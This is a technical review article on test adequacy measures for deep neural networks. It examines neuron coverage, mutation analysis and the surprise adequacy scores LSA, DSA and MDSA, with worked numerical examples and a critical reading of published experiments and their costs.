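# Surprise-based and mutation-based test adequacy for deep neural networks

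## Test adequacy for neural networks and the case against neuron coverage

Test adequacy measures how thoroughly a test set exercises a piece of software. Testers use it to decide whether to trust a good test result. The idea comes from conventional programming, and since 2017 software engineers have tried to apply it to deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set by training on example data. The first measure they proposed was neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a test set activates. Many papers on neuron coverage followed, and then a series of experiments produced unfavourable results. Researchers have since proposed two other families of measures. One compares test inputs with the training data, and the other counts how many deliberately damaged copies of the network a test set distinguishes from the original.

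### What accuracy leaves out

Developers often test a network by splitting a labelled dataset at random, training on one part and reporting accuracy on the other. Anything missing from the dataset is then missing from both parts. A steering model can score 99 percent because the dataset has no night scenes. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found a driving network that correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same scene. Measuring accuracy would have revealed that failure only if the test set had included the darker image. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, cite the fact that test data usually fail to represent later data as a reason to keep testing a model after release.

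An adequacy measure scores the test set itself. Ideally, a tester can use it to judge which of two sets is stronger, what sort of input is missing and when to stop adding tests. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) derive some formal conditions from these uses. Adding tests should never lower the score, the order of the tests should not matter, and the score should have a known maximum so that testers can tell what fraction of the job is done.

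These conditions are easy to break. Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion that scores a test set by how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. If two test inputs give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set contains the smaller one. Its designers addressed this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the inputs. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test data 20 times, the lowest score was as much as 10.42 percent below the highest.

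### From code coverage to neuron coverage

The standard adequacy measures for ordinary programs are structural. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes they trigger at decision points such as an "if". Some safety standards set a minimum level for such coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100 percent statement coverage for software at two of its criticality levels.

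Neither measure is useful for a neural network. The code that runs a network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and all of it executes whatever the input. The network's ability to distinguish a cat from a truck depends on its weights, which the code treats as data. Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on 15 networks for images, driving and malware detection. Ten random inputs executed every line of the Python code for every network, and a single input was enough for most of them.

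Their replacement treats neurons as the statements of the program. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the outputs of the units before it. For a network with neurons N, a test set T and a threshold t that the tester chooses:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons in N)

With t at 0.75, the ten inputs that had covered all the code covered between 0.3 and 33.1 percent of the neurons. Neuron coverage could therefore potentially distinguish a weak test set from a strong one, which code coverage could not do.

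A single threshold describes a neuron only coarsely, so Ma and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value that each neuron takes on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that test inputs reach. Boundary coverage measures the share of regions outside the range that test inputs reach, where each neuron has one region below its training minimum and one above its maximum. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper regions.

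Suppose a network has three neurons, each with a training range from 0 to 1, and a test set of two inputs. The first input produces the values 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second produces 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2.

| Criterion | What counts as covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | the second and third neurons | 2/3 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 4 | one section of the first neuron, two of the second, one of the third | 4/12 |
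| Boundary coverage | the region above the third neuron's range | 1/6 |
| Strong activation coverage | the same region, counting upper regions only | 1/3 |

The same two inputs score anywhere from a sixth to two thirds, and the threshold matters just as much. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied eight networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Coverage of the original test images averaged 85.6 percent across these networks with the threshold at 0 and 1.2 percent at 0.75.

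### The evidence for coverage, and against it

Early results for neuron coverage were encouraging. Pei and colleagues found that pairs of digit images with different labels shared fewer active neurons than pairs with the same label (45.9 against 74.2, out of about 84 active in each case), so coverage responds to variety in the inputs. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial images are ones that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network err. On one small network, strong activation coverage rose from 13.5 to 27.7 percent with one attack method but did not change with another. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

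The rise in coverage doesn't show that the errors caused it, because the enlarged sets were twice the size of the original and adding inputs can never lower this kind of coverage. Showing that would require knowing how much coverage the same number of harmless new images would have added. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on five transformer language models, using seven coverage criteria. Erroneous inputs added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with noise, and the paper attributes most of the gain to the inputs being new. Coverage was a better measure of variety, tracking the diversity of the inputs' distribution in 26 of 33 configurations and the diversity of their categories in 30.

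Harel-Canada and colleagues had already studied the more practical question of what happens when a tester tries to raise coverage. They added a term to the objective of two standard attack algorithms. The term rewards evenly spread neuron activations, which pushes previously inactive neurons above the threshold. Each test suite started from 100 images, split equally among the classes. They produced 2,095 suites by varying the attack, the network, the layer and the weight on the new term, then correlated coverage with three qualities of a suite.

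The first was defect detection, measured as the share of altered images that fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive, both for the same network under the same attack. The second was naturalness, scored with two measures of image realism from research on image generators. Of those 64 correlations, 44 were negative and 1 was strongly positive. The third was how evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes. For this, 21 correlations were negative and 3 were strongly positive, and the extra coverage tended to come from steering images towards classes that activate many neurons anyway.

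Some of the damage to defect detection may come from the method, because an attack that has to serve a second goal has less freedom to pursue the first. The average success rate fell from 65 percent with no weight on the coverage term to 35 percent with the heaviest weight. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests than against using it to describe an existing test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they do not call it useless.

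Other work compared coverage with robustness, meaning a network's resistance to small changes in its input. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 for neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an attacker must alter an input to change the output. These correlations are weak and negative, whereas positive ones would support neuron coverage. This evidence is less direct, though, because it compares networks, while an adequacy measure has to compare test sets.

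Another objection applies to neuron coverage however it is calculated. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage shows only that the tests touched many of the features the network learned in training. A test set that omits the same cases as the training data can therefore score very well. If the training set had no night scenes, the network may have no neurons for night driving, and then leaving night scenes out of the tests will not lower the coverage score.

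In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) link a slight dip in publications on coverage in 2021 to the growing scepticism about it, and they describe a recovery from 2022 with new kinds of criteria.

### Three things that papers call a fault

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from what each study counts, and the word "fault" covers at least three different things.

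A misprediction is a single input on which the model gives the wrong output. Harel-Canada and colleagues count mispredictions on adversarial images as "defects". Mispredictions are easy to count if the inputs are labelled, but many of them can reflect the same problem. Suppose one test set contains forty images of a 4 that the network classifies as a 9, while another contains one such image and four errors of unrelated kinds. The first set has more mispredictions, forty to five, but most testers would prefer the second.

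A failure cluster is a group of similar mispredictions that are assumed to share one cause. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm to group mispredicted images by their visual features and labels, and they call each cluster a fault. To test the assumption, they retrained a network with 85 percent of one cluster added to its training data. The network, which had been wrong on every image in that cluster, then got about 67 percent of the held-back images right, compared with about 28 percent of the images in the other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to correspond to separate problems, with a fair amount of overlap.

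A real fault is a developer's mistake in the data, architecture or training code that makes the trained model worse. Examples include a batch of wrong labels and a badly chosen learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Real faults are the closest match to bugs in ordinary software, but they are the hardest of the three to count because researchers need a documented mistake and its correction. They also don't correspond one-to-one with clusters, since one bad setting can produce errors of every kind, and some errors come from ambiguous images rather than from a mistake.

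Most of the early support for coverage came from adversarial inputs, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested it on natural ones. They drew random subsets of 100 to 1,000 images for six combinations of network and dataset, and compared each subset's coverage with the number of failure clusters represented in it. Neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage each had a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters in 2 of 30 settings, and k-multisection coverage did in 5. At a 5 percent significance level, one or two of 30 tests would be expected to be significant by chance alone, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from chance. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues had also found no significant correlation between coverage and misprediction rates.

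The 2021 version of *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* gives an explanation from Li and colleagues for why coverage would respond to adversarial errors and miss natural ones. According to them, adversarial inputs are spread throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, whereas natural inputs that the network gets wrong are sparse in it. A tester who covers more of the space will therefore keep finding adversarial inputs but seldom find the misclassified natural ones.

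### Two replacements

Mutation analysis evaluates tests by whether they detect deliberate faults. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the method for ordinary software in 1978, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on all of them. The tests kill a mutant if they give a different result on it than on the original program, and the score is the share of mutants killed. For example, a program might admit anyone whose age is at least 18, while a mutant admits only those whose age is greater than 18. Tests with the ages 10 and 40 execute every statement and both branches, but the mutant passes them. Only a test at exactly 18 kills it. The surviving mutant shows the tester that this input is missing, which full branch coverage does not reveal.

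Real bugs are often more complicated than a changed comparison sign, so mutation testing assumes that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple errors will also catch most of the complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward called this the coupling effect. Jeff Offutt tested it in 1992 by planting two or three errors at once in small programs, and found that tests built to kill the single-error mutants killed nearly all of the others. This result supports the coupling effect for combinations of simple errors, but it is weaker evidence about the mistakes programmers really make.

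For neural networks, a mutant is a copy of the model with a small defect, which researchers introduce either by changing the trained weights or by corrupting the data or training code and retraining. The coupling effect is harder to assume here because changing one training setting can shift every weight in the network, which makes it unclear what counts as a "simple" error. Mutants are appealing because they can stand in for real faults, and Kim and colleagues recommend using them this way while no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists. They also show that mutation results can differ from a count of mispredictions. They perturbed the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without changing any of the network's predictions. The perturbed set therefore produced no more mispredictions than the original, but it killed 46 of 101 mutants, while the original killed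 44. The difference is small, but it contradicts the assumption being tested, that the perturbed set must be weaker.

Surprise adequacy also uses neuron values, but it measures how unusual the network's internal response to each test input is compared with its responses to the training data. An image much like thousands of training images gets a low score, and a strange one gets a high score. The reasoning, as Guo and colleagues describe it, is that a good test set should range from inputs close to the training data to inputs very different from it. Surprise coverage measures how much of that range a test set fills. The first comparisons favoured this approach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that higher coverage generally did not go with more effective tests for neuron-based criteria, but did for surprise-type criteria on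 more than half of the subjects. That study relied on adversarial inputs too, so its result does not settle how surprise scores behave on natural errors.

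## Measuring how far one input lies from the training data

Coverage criteria score whole test sets, so they are of little use for comparing two single inputs. Under k-multisection coverage, an ordinary image puts each neuron into exactly one of its k sections, so almost every image scores 1/k. The criterion also doesn't record how far a neuron's value falls outside its training range. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed surprise adequacy, a score for individual inputs that keeps this information. They advised testers to look for inputs that are surprising but not too surprising. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign might score very high on a network that classifies animals, but it would be irrelevant to testing it.

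### From an input to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run every training input through the network and record the neurons' values. The vector of values that one input produces is its activation trace.
2. Choose a layer and keep only the values from that layer.
3. Drop the neurons whose values barely vary across the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used a variance threshold of 0.00001.
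4. Run the new input through the network and find the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.
5. Score the new trace by how far it lies from the traces of those training inputs.

Choosing one layer and dropping low-variance neurons mainly saves computation. But the variance threshold removes neurons that stay near zero on all the training data, and if one of these fired on a new input, it would be good evidence that the input is unusual.

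The calculation compares a new input with the training data for its predicted class, so the input needs no label. If the network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 9, the calculation compares the image with the nines, where it may look unusual even if it would be ordinary among the fours. Networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle, have no classes, so the calculation compares their inputs with all the training data.

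### LSA: how thinly the training data are spread

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how sparse the training traces are around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, a method that places a bell-shaped curve over each training trace and averages the curves. With training traces a₁ to aₙ, a new trace a and a Gaussian curve K:

f(a) = (1/n) × [K(a − a₁) + … + K(a − aₙ)]

LSA = −log f(a)

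Suppose the layer has a single neuron, which took the values 0, 1 and 2 on the training data, and the curves have a standard deviation, or bandwidth, of 1. If a new input gives the neuron a value of 1, the heights of the three curves at that point are 0.242, 0.399 and 0.242. Their average is 0.294, and the score is the negative natural logarithm of that average, 1.22. If the input gives a value of 4 instead, the average height is 0.0195 and the score is 3.94.

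A narrower bandwidth of 0.1 changes both the scale and the ranking:

| Neuron value of the new input | LSA, bandwidth 1 | LSA, bandwidth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 11.52 |
| 2.2 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 199.7 |

When the curves are wide, 0.5 is less surprising than 2.2 because it lies between two training values, but when they are narrow, 0.5 is far more surprising because 2.2 is closer to its nearest training value. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the width of the curves, called the bandwidth, by Scott's rule, a standard formula that depends on the number of data points and dimensions.

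LSA has no fixed range either. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) evaluated their own method at greater length in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, where they set the scale at −200 to 400 for one network and −180 to 2,000 for another. A score of 300 therefore means little unless the tester knows how other inputs score on the same network.

### DSA and the class boundary

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works only for classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace in the predicted class, and then measures how far that training trace is from the nearest trace of any other class:

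DSA = (distance from the new trace to the nearest same-class trace) / (distance from that same-class trace to the nearest trace of another class)

The division adjusts for the spacing of the classes, so that a given distance counts for more where two classes lie close together.

These distances only partly indicate how close an input is to the class boundary, as a small example shows. Kim and colleagues argued in 2018 that they give a sense of this closeness, and *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on selecting tests for fine-tuned networks, likewise describes DSA as giving priority to inputs near decision boundaries. In the example, class A has training traces at (0, 0) and (1, 0), class B has one at (4, 0), and the network assigns all four new inputs to class A.

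| New trace | Distance to nearest A trace | Distance from that A trace to B | DSA | Distance from new trace to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| (2.5, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 6 |
| (−4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The input at (−2, 0) scores higher than the one at (2, 0), even though it is on the far side of class A from class B. It ties with the input at (2.5, 0), which lies midway between the nearest traces of the two classes, and the input farthest from class B scores highest.

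This happens because the formula doesn't include the distance from the new input to the other class. Dividing by that distance instead would give scores of 1/2, 1, 1/3 and 1/2, with the highest at the midpoint. DSA rises as an input moves away from class A, whether it moves towards class B or in another direction. A high score means the input is far from its own class relative to the local gap between classes. Some inputs with high scores will be boundary cases, and others will just be unusual.

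### MDSA: a summary in place of the stored traces

LSA and DSA both compare each new input with the stored training traces one by one, which becomes slow when there are many of them. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, ran into this problem while working with Hyundai on road images for self-driving cars. They proposed a third score, Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA). It summarises the training traces by their mean μ and their covariance matrix S, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together:

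MDSA = √[(a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)]

For a single neuron, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The training values 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1, so an input at 1 scores 0 and an input at 4 scores 3.

With several neurons, the formula also accounts for the correlation between them. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A trace one unit above the mean on both neurons scores 1.03. A trace one unit above the mean on the first and one unit below on the second scores 4.47, although both traces are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance. The second trace scores higher because the training data hardly ever produced that combination.

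Printed versions of the MDSA formula differ, so readers who implement it should check which one they are using. Kim and colleagues (2023) printed it without inverting the covariance matrix, which, taken literally, would reverse the order of those two traces. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which applies all three scores to language models for code, omits the square root, which changes the values but not the ranking.

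MDSA treats the training traces as a single cloud around one centre. If half of them lie near 0 and half near 10, with a mean of 5, a new input at 5 scores 0 even though no training input was near it. LSA would give that input a high score if the bandwidth were small enough. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a variant that addresses this problem by dividing the traces into clusters and computing MDSA separately for each. Computing MDSA separately for each predicted class also helps if each class forms a reasonably compact cloud.

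### The first experiments

In 2018 Kim and colleagues tested whether surprising inputs are harder to classify. They used one network for MNIST, with 99.31 percent accuracy, and one for CIFAR-10, with 82.27 percent. They measured accuracy on progressively larger sets of test images, adding the least surprising images first, and found that accuracy fell as the sets grew to include more surprising ones. The images were ordinary rather than adversarial, so the result applies directly to natural errors. Kim and colleagues later found the same trend on larger datasets, including ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

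An input can also be surprising without being difficult. In the 2023 evaluation, some road images with a brownish tinge had high scores despite little distortion. Kim and colleagues suggest that the colour was rare in the training data.

Their second check in 2018 was whether the scores could detect adversarial images. They created 10,000 such images with each of five attacks on each network. They trained a simple classifier on the surprise scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 adversarial images to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the remaining 18,000. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random adversarial image above a random original one, so guessing gives 50 percent. With DSA computed from all neurons, the AUC was between 96.97 and 99.38 percent on MNIST and between 71.66 and 92.84 percent on CIFAR-10.

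These figures show that surprise scores respond to altered images, at least on small networks. The detector only had to separate altered images from originals, so the figures don't measure how well the scores identify the network's own errors.

### Sensitivity to the layer and the neurons

The detection results depend heavily on the layer. One of the five attacks, Carlini-Wagner, searches for a very small change that alters the prediction. On MNIST, LSA detected its images with an AUC of 99.48 percent when Kim and colleagues used the first activation layer, but only 37.96 percent, worse than guessing, when they used the last hidden layer. According to them, the adversarial images were less surprising than ordinary test images in that layer. DSA reached 99.10 percent from the same layer, so the traces did contain the information needed to detect the attack.

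No single layer works for every attack. The fast gradient sign method alters an image in one step, in the direction that most increases the network's error, while other attacks repeat such steps many times. On CIFAR-10, LSA from a late layer scored 99.77 percent at detecting one repeated-step attack but only 63.46 percent at detecting the single-step attack. LSA from an early layer scored 93.31 percent on the single-step attack and 78.89 percent on the repeated-step attack. A tester who does not know how future inputs will differ from the training data therefore has little basis for choosing between the two layers.

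Kim and colleagues' 2023 evaluation found that the deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of score, network and attack. Researchers had often assumed this layer would be best because it represents the highest-level features of an image. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs many adequacy measures through one interface. It lets users choose the layer for LSA and DSA, and picks one if they don't.

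The variance threshold can matter as much. For the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, Kim and colleagues report that LSA detected Carlini-Wagner images with an AUC of 68.88 percent using all 128 neurons, 33.64 percent without the 8 least variable, and 64.45 percent without the 17 least variable. Part of this variation may come from the detector. Reversing the ranking of a detector with an AUC of 66.36 percent would give 33.64 percent, so the detector may have learned the relation backwards in the run that left out 8 neurons.

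A threshold that suits one network may be useless on another. A variance threshold of 0.1 removed every neuron in the chosen layers of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but left 42 of 128 neurons in a network for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

### The 77.5 percent retraining gain

Kim, Feldt and Yoo's best-known result, from 2018, was that retraining on inputs chosen by surprise could improve accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5 percent. This gain is relative, and the underlying accuracy is low.

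They divided the surprise scale into four overlapping ranges, from the lowest quarter to the whole scale. From each range they drew 100 adversarial images at random, trained the network on them for five more rounds, and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images. They did this 20 times for each setting. The 77.5 percent comes from MNIST under the fast gradient sign method:

| Images drawn from | Mean accuracy, DSA (%) | Mean accuracy, LSA (%) |
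|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.65 | 11.65 |
| Lowest quarter of the scale | 15.60 | 25.81 |
| Lowest half | 19.67 | 28.45 |
| Lowest three quarters | 26.37 | 29.66 |
| Whole scale | 27.69 | 23.70 |

The 77.5 percent gain under DSA is a rise in accuracy of 12 percentage points, from 15.60 to 27.69 percent. (In their text, Kim and colleagues give the higher figure as 28.69, which does not match the percentage gain.) The retrained network still got more than 72 percent of the adversarial images wrong. Under LSA, the whole scale gave the worst result of the four ranges.

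The choice of baseline is also a problem. Drawing from the whole scale is close to drawing at random from all the adversarial images, since the scale excludes only those above its upper limit. The experiment therefore suggests that retraining on only the least surprising images can be a mistake, but it does not show that selecting images by surprise is better than selecting them at random.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2023 evaluation, the same comparison gave 24.57 and 28.86 percent, a relative gain of about 17 percent. The whole scale did best in 39 of 66 configurations, but usually by a small margin. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, retraining lowered accuracy against two of the attacks, whichever score and range they used.

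They now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining. They explain that an input with a high score is unlike the training data, but other inputs may matter more for improving the network. How much training the network has already had may also matter.

### The same network trained 100 times

Training begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up somewhat different. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, measured how much this affects surprise scores by training one MNIST network 100 times. For each copy, they tested how well LSA and DSA separated the original test images from adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, and from images with realistic corruptions such as changes in contrast.

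On the adversarial images, the mean AUC was 97.1 percent for DSA and 92.4 percent for LSA, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4 points. On the corrupted images, the means were 83.5 percent for DSA and 77.9 percent for LSA, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.8 points. Both scores thus passed the original check on new data, but they were clearly weaker on the corrupted images, whose realistic changes are more like those in the inputs a deployed network is likely to receive.

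For LSA, the AUC on adversarial images ranged from 88.2 percent on one copy of the network to 96.3 percent on another. A researcher who tested LSA on a single network could easily mistake a difference of this size for a real difference between methods. DSA was steadier. (The lowest DSA value that Weiss and colleagues print for adversarial images, 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, must be a misprint, because a single value that low would make the standard deviation far larger than the one they report.)

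The bandwidth affected both the average AUC of LSA and how much the AUC varied across the 100 copies. Scott's rule and the similar Silverman's rule both gave good and fairly stable results.

Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. Averaging is sensible for comparing methods but less helpful for assessing a particular network before its release, because the average also reflects the other networks. They used only MNIST, a small, clean dataset, so the spread across networks could be quite different on larger datasets.

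### Computing cost

The three scores differ greatly in cost. In 2023 Kim and colleagues published these running times, in seconds, for scoring each dataset's test images against its full training set:

| Dataset | Training images | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 84 | 494 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89 | 432 | 26 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 325 | 1,805 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 16,276 | not reported | 15,304 |

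MDSA is by far the fastest on the small datasets, but on ImageNet it takes over four hours, only 6 percent less than LSA. Most of that time is spent running the network on the training images to record their traces, which a faster formula cannot avoid. However, testers need to do this only once for each trained network. After that, the time MDSA takes to score a new input does not depend on the size of the training set.

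Better code makes DSA much faster to compute. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original program to process many inputs at once while giving the same results. The time to score 10,000 MNIST images fell from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop, and from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds on a desktop. For LSA, the time fell from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop and did not change on the desktop. These times exclude the one-off preparation.

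Processing many inputs at once takes more memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that DSA with 1,600 neurons, 60,000 training images and eight parallel threads of 32 inputs each could need more than 98.3 gigabytes. In LSA, rounding errors with many neurons can crash the density estimate. Their version of LSA prevents most crashes by slightly adjusting the covariance matrix, and returns a surprise of 0 in the rare cases where the estimate still fails. Users could mistake those zeros for genuine scores.

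Another way to save time is to use only a sample of the training data. Weiss and colleagues found that DSA with a random third of the MNIST training set lost less than 1 percent of its ability to detect adversarial images. LSA still performed well with half. The researchers also tried two more elaborate sampling methods, one that kept the least surprising training images and one that avoided near-duplicates, but neither was better overall than random sampling.

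Kim and colleagues cut the training data used in the calculation to a tenth. This made it about five times faster on average and mostly preserved the ranking of the test inputs. On MNIST, for instance, the rank correlation with the full calculation was 0.94 for LSA, 0.88 for DSA and 0.98 for MDSA, where 1 means an identical order.

On CIFAR-100, however, the correlation for MDSA fell to 0.64 and LSA produced no usable result, probably because the dataset has so many classes. It has 500 training images per class, so a 10% sample contains only about 50 from each. When computed for each class, both scores depend on how the 64 neurons in a trace vary together, and 50 traces are too few to determine this. The safe sample size therefore depends on the number of images per class as well as the size of the whole dataset.

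Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation. Whether it can replace LSA and DSA depends on the network. On SVHN, the three scores ranked the test images similarly, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.94. On CIFAR-10, however, DSA correlated only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA, so a tester who switched from DSA to MDSA would get a largely different list of surprising images.

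The amount of computation has also put off at least one company. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) reports on work with Axis Communications, whose datasets contain between 100,000 and 10 million images, often in full high definition. A team at Axis tried surprise adequacy as a guide to what further data to collect, but after comparing several measures it chose a different one, partly because the surprise calculation did not scale to its data. At the speed of the SVHN run in the table, DSA would take nearly three days to compare the same number of test images with 10 million training images, without allowing for larger images. The complaint seems to concern the calculation as proposed in 2018, so MDSA or sampling might have changed the outcome. Axis encouraged research on computing surprise from representative subsets.

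Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which industrial practitioners found existing test measures hard to use because the tools work in different ways and some have no public code.

### Scoring without the training data

All three scores need the training data, which a tester may not have. A company might download a trained network whose data are private or under copyright. Kim and Yoo (2025), in *DANDI*, replace the missing data with pictures from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They prompt it with "A real image of" followed by a class name, run the resulting pictures through the network under test, and compute LSA against those traces. The tester no longer needs the training data, but someone still has to generate the pictures and record their traces.

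To test the method, they ranked the same images by LSA twice, once against the real training data and once against the generated pictures. The average rank correlation was 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.852 on 15 ImageNet classes. The lowest correlations for a single class were 0.712 for frogs in CIFAR-10 and 0.738 for orangutans in ImageNet. The generated pictures therefore reproduce most of the ranking, but the raw scores often covered a different range, so a threshold set on one version would not carry over to the other.

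The image generator can also produce images that don't fit the dataset's definition of a class. CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, but the prompt "a truck" may well produce them. When Kim and Yoo used the prompt "a big truck" instead, the correlation for that class rose from 0.783 to 0.820. They could make this correction because they knew how CIFAR-10 defines its classes, which a tester without the training data may not know.

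A more basic limit is that generated pictures may not match the real training set they replace. If the real set had no trucks at night but the generator produces some, a night-time truck could look familiar when it should be surprising. Generated pictures may also be more typical than real ones, which could make a familiar input look surprising. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.60 percent of the generated pictures correctly, compared with 77.06 percent of the real test images. Kim and Yoo's results come from datasets where the generated and real pictures mostly matched, so they provide little evidence about training sets with large gaps.

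## Coverage of a test set over surprise scores and input features

Surprise adequacy scores one input at a time, but a tester also needs a score for the whole test set. Average surprise can't distinguish a set of moderately surprising inputs from a mixture of ordinary and very strange ones. In 2018 Kim and colleagues proposed surprise coverage, which measures how much of the range of surprise scores the inputs cover. A later measure, input distribution coverage, counts combinations of features in the inputs themselves and ignores how the network reacts to them.

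### Filling the surprise scale

The tester chooses an upper bound U and divides the scale from 0 to U into n equal intervals. Interval i runs from U × (i − 1)/n up to and including U × i/n. Then:

surprise coverage = (number of intervals that contain the score of at least one test input) / n

The measure is called LSC when the scores are LSA (based on likelihood) and DSC when they are DSA (based on distances).

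With U = 2 and n = 10, each interval is 0.2 wide. Suppose a small, varied test set has five inputs with DSA scores of 0.15, 0.55, 0.95, 1.35 and 1.75. Each score falls in a different interval, so coverage is 5/10, or 50 percent. A large, uniform set has 1,000 inputs with scores spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.55. These scores fall in only two intervals, so coverage is 20 percent. The smaller set has higher coverage, as intended, because its scores are more varied.

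Coverage still depends on the size of the test set, because each input has one score and can fill at most one interval. A set of m inputs therefore can't exceed a coverage of m/n. The five varied inputs have already reached their limit of 50 percent. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 intervals in their experiments, so 100 inputs could not have covered more than 10 percent. Even 1,000 inputs whose scores were equally likely to land in any interval would fill only about 63 percent of the intervals on average, because some would receive several scores. Comparing the coverage of test sets of different sizes is therefore risky.

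Each input has one surprise score and fills at most one interval, so a tester can find a minimal set with the same surprise coverage by keeping one input from each filled interval. The equivalent task for statement coverage is a hard optimisation problem, because one test can execute many statements. The 10,000 MNIST test images fill 460 of 1,000 intervals, a DSC of 46 percent, so 460 of them would score the same as the full set. The other 9,540 could contain any number of errors without affecting the score.

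### The upper bound

The formula needs an upper bound because there is no limit to how surprising an input can be. The choice can change which of two test sets looks better, as the two example sets show when n stays at 10:

| Upper bound U | Varied set, 5 inputs | Uniform set, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |

With U = 1, two of the varied inputs score above U and don't count towards coverage, while the narrower intervals divide the uniform set more finely. The uniform set then has higher coverage than the varied set.

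Kim and colleagues chose the bounds, the layer and the number of intervals by hand. For LSC they used an upper bound of 2,000 for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10, and 150 and 5 for two networks that predict steering angles. For DSC they used 2 for both image classifiers. LSA scores can also be negative, and under the 2018 formula a negative score fills no interval.

A tester also has to fix the bounds before looking at the test set. If the tester set U to the highest score in the set, which is 1.75 for the five varied inputs, coverage would be 50 percent. Adding a sixth input with a score of 10 would raise U to 10 and lower coverage to 30 percent, even though adding tests should never lower an adequacy score. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *TEASMA*, a method for predicting how many kinds of failure a test set will find. They choose the layer, the number of intervals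 and both bounds while working with the training data, then reuse these settings for every test set.

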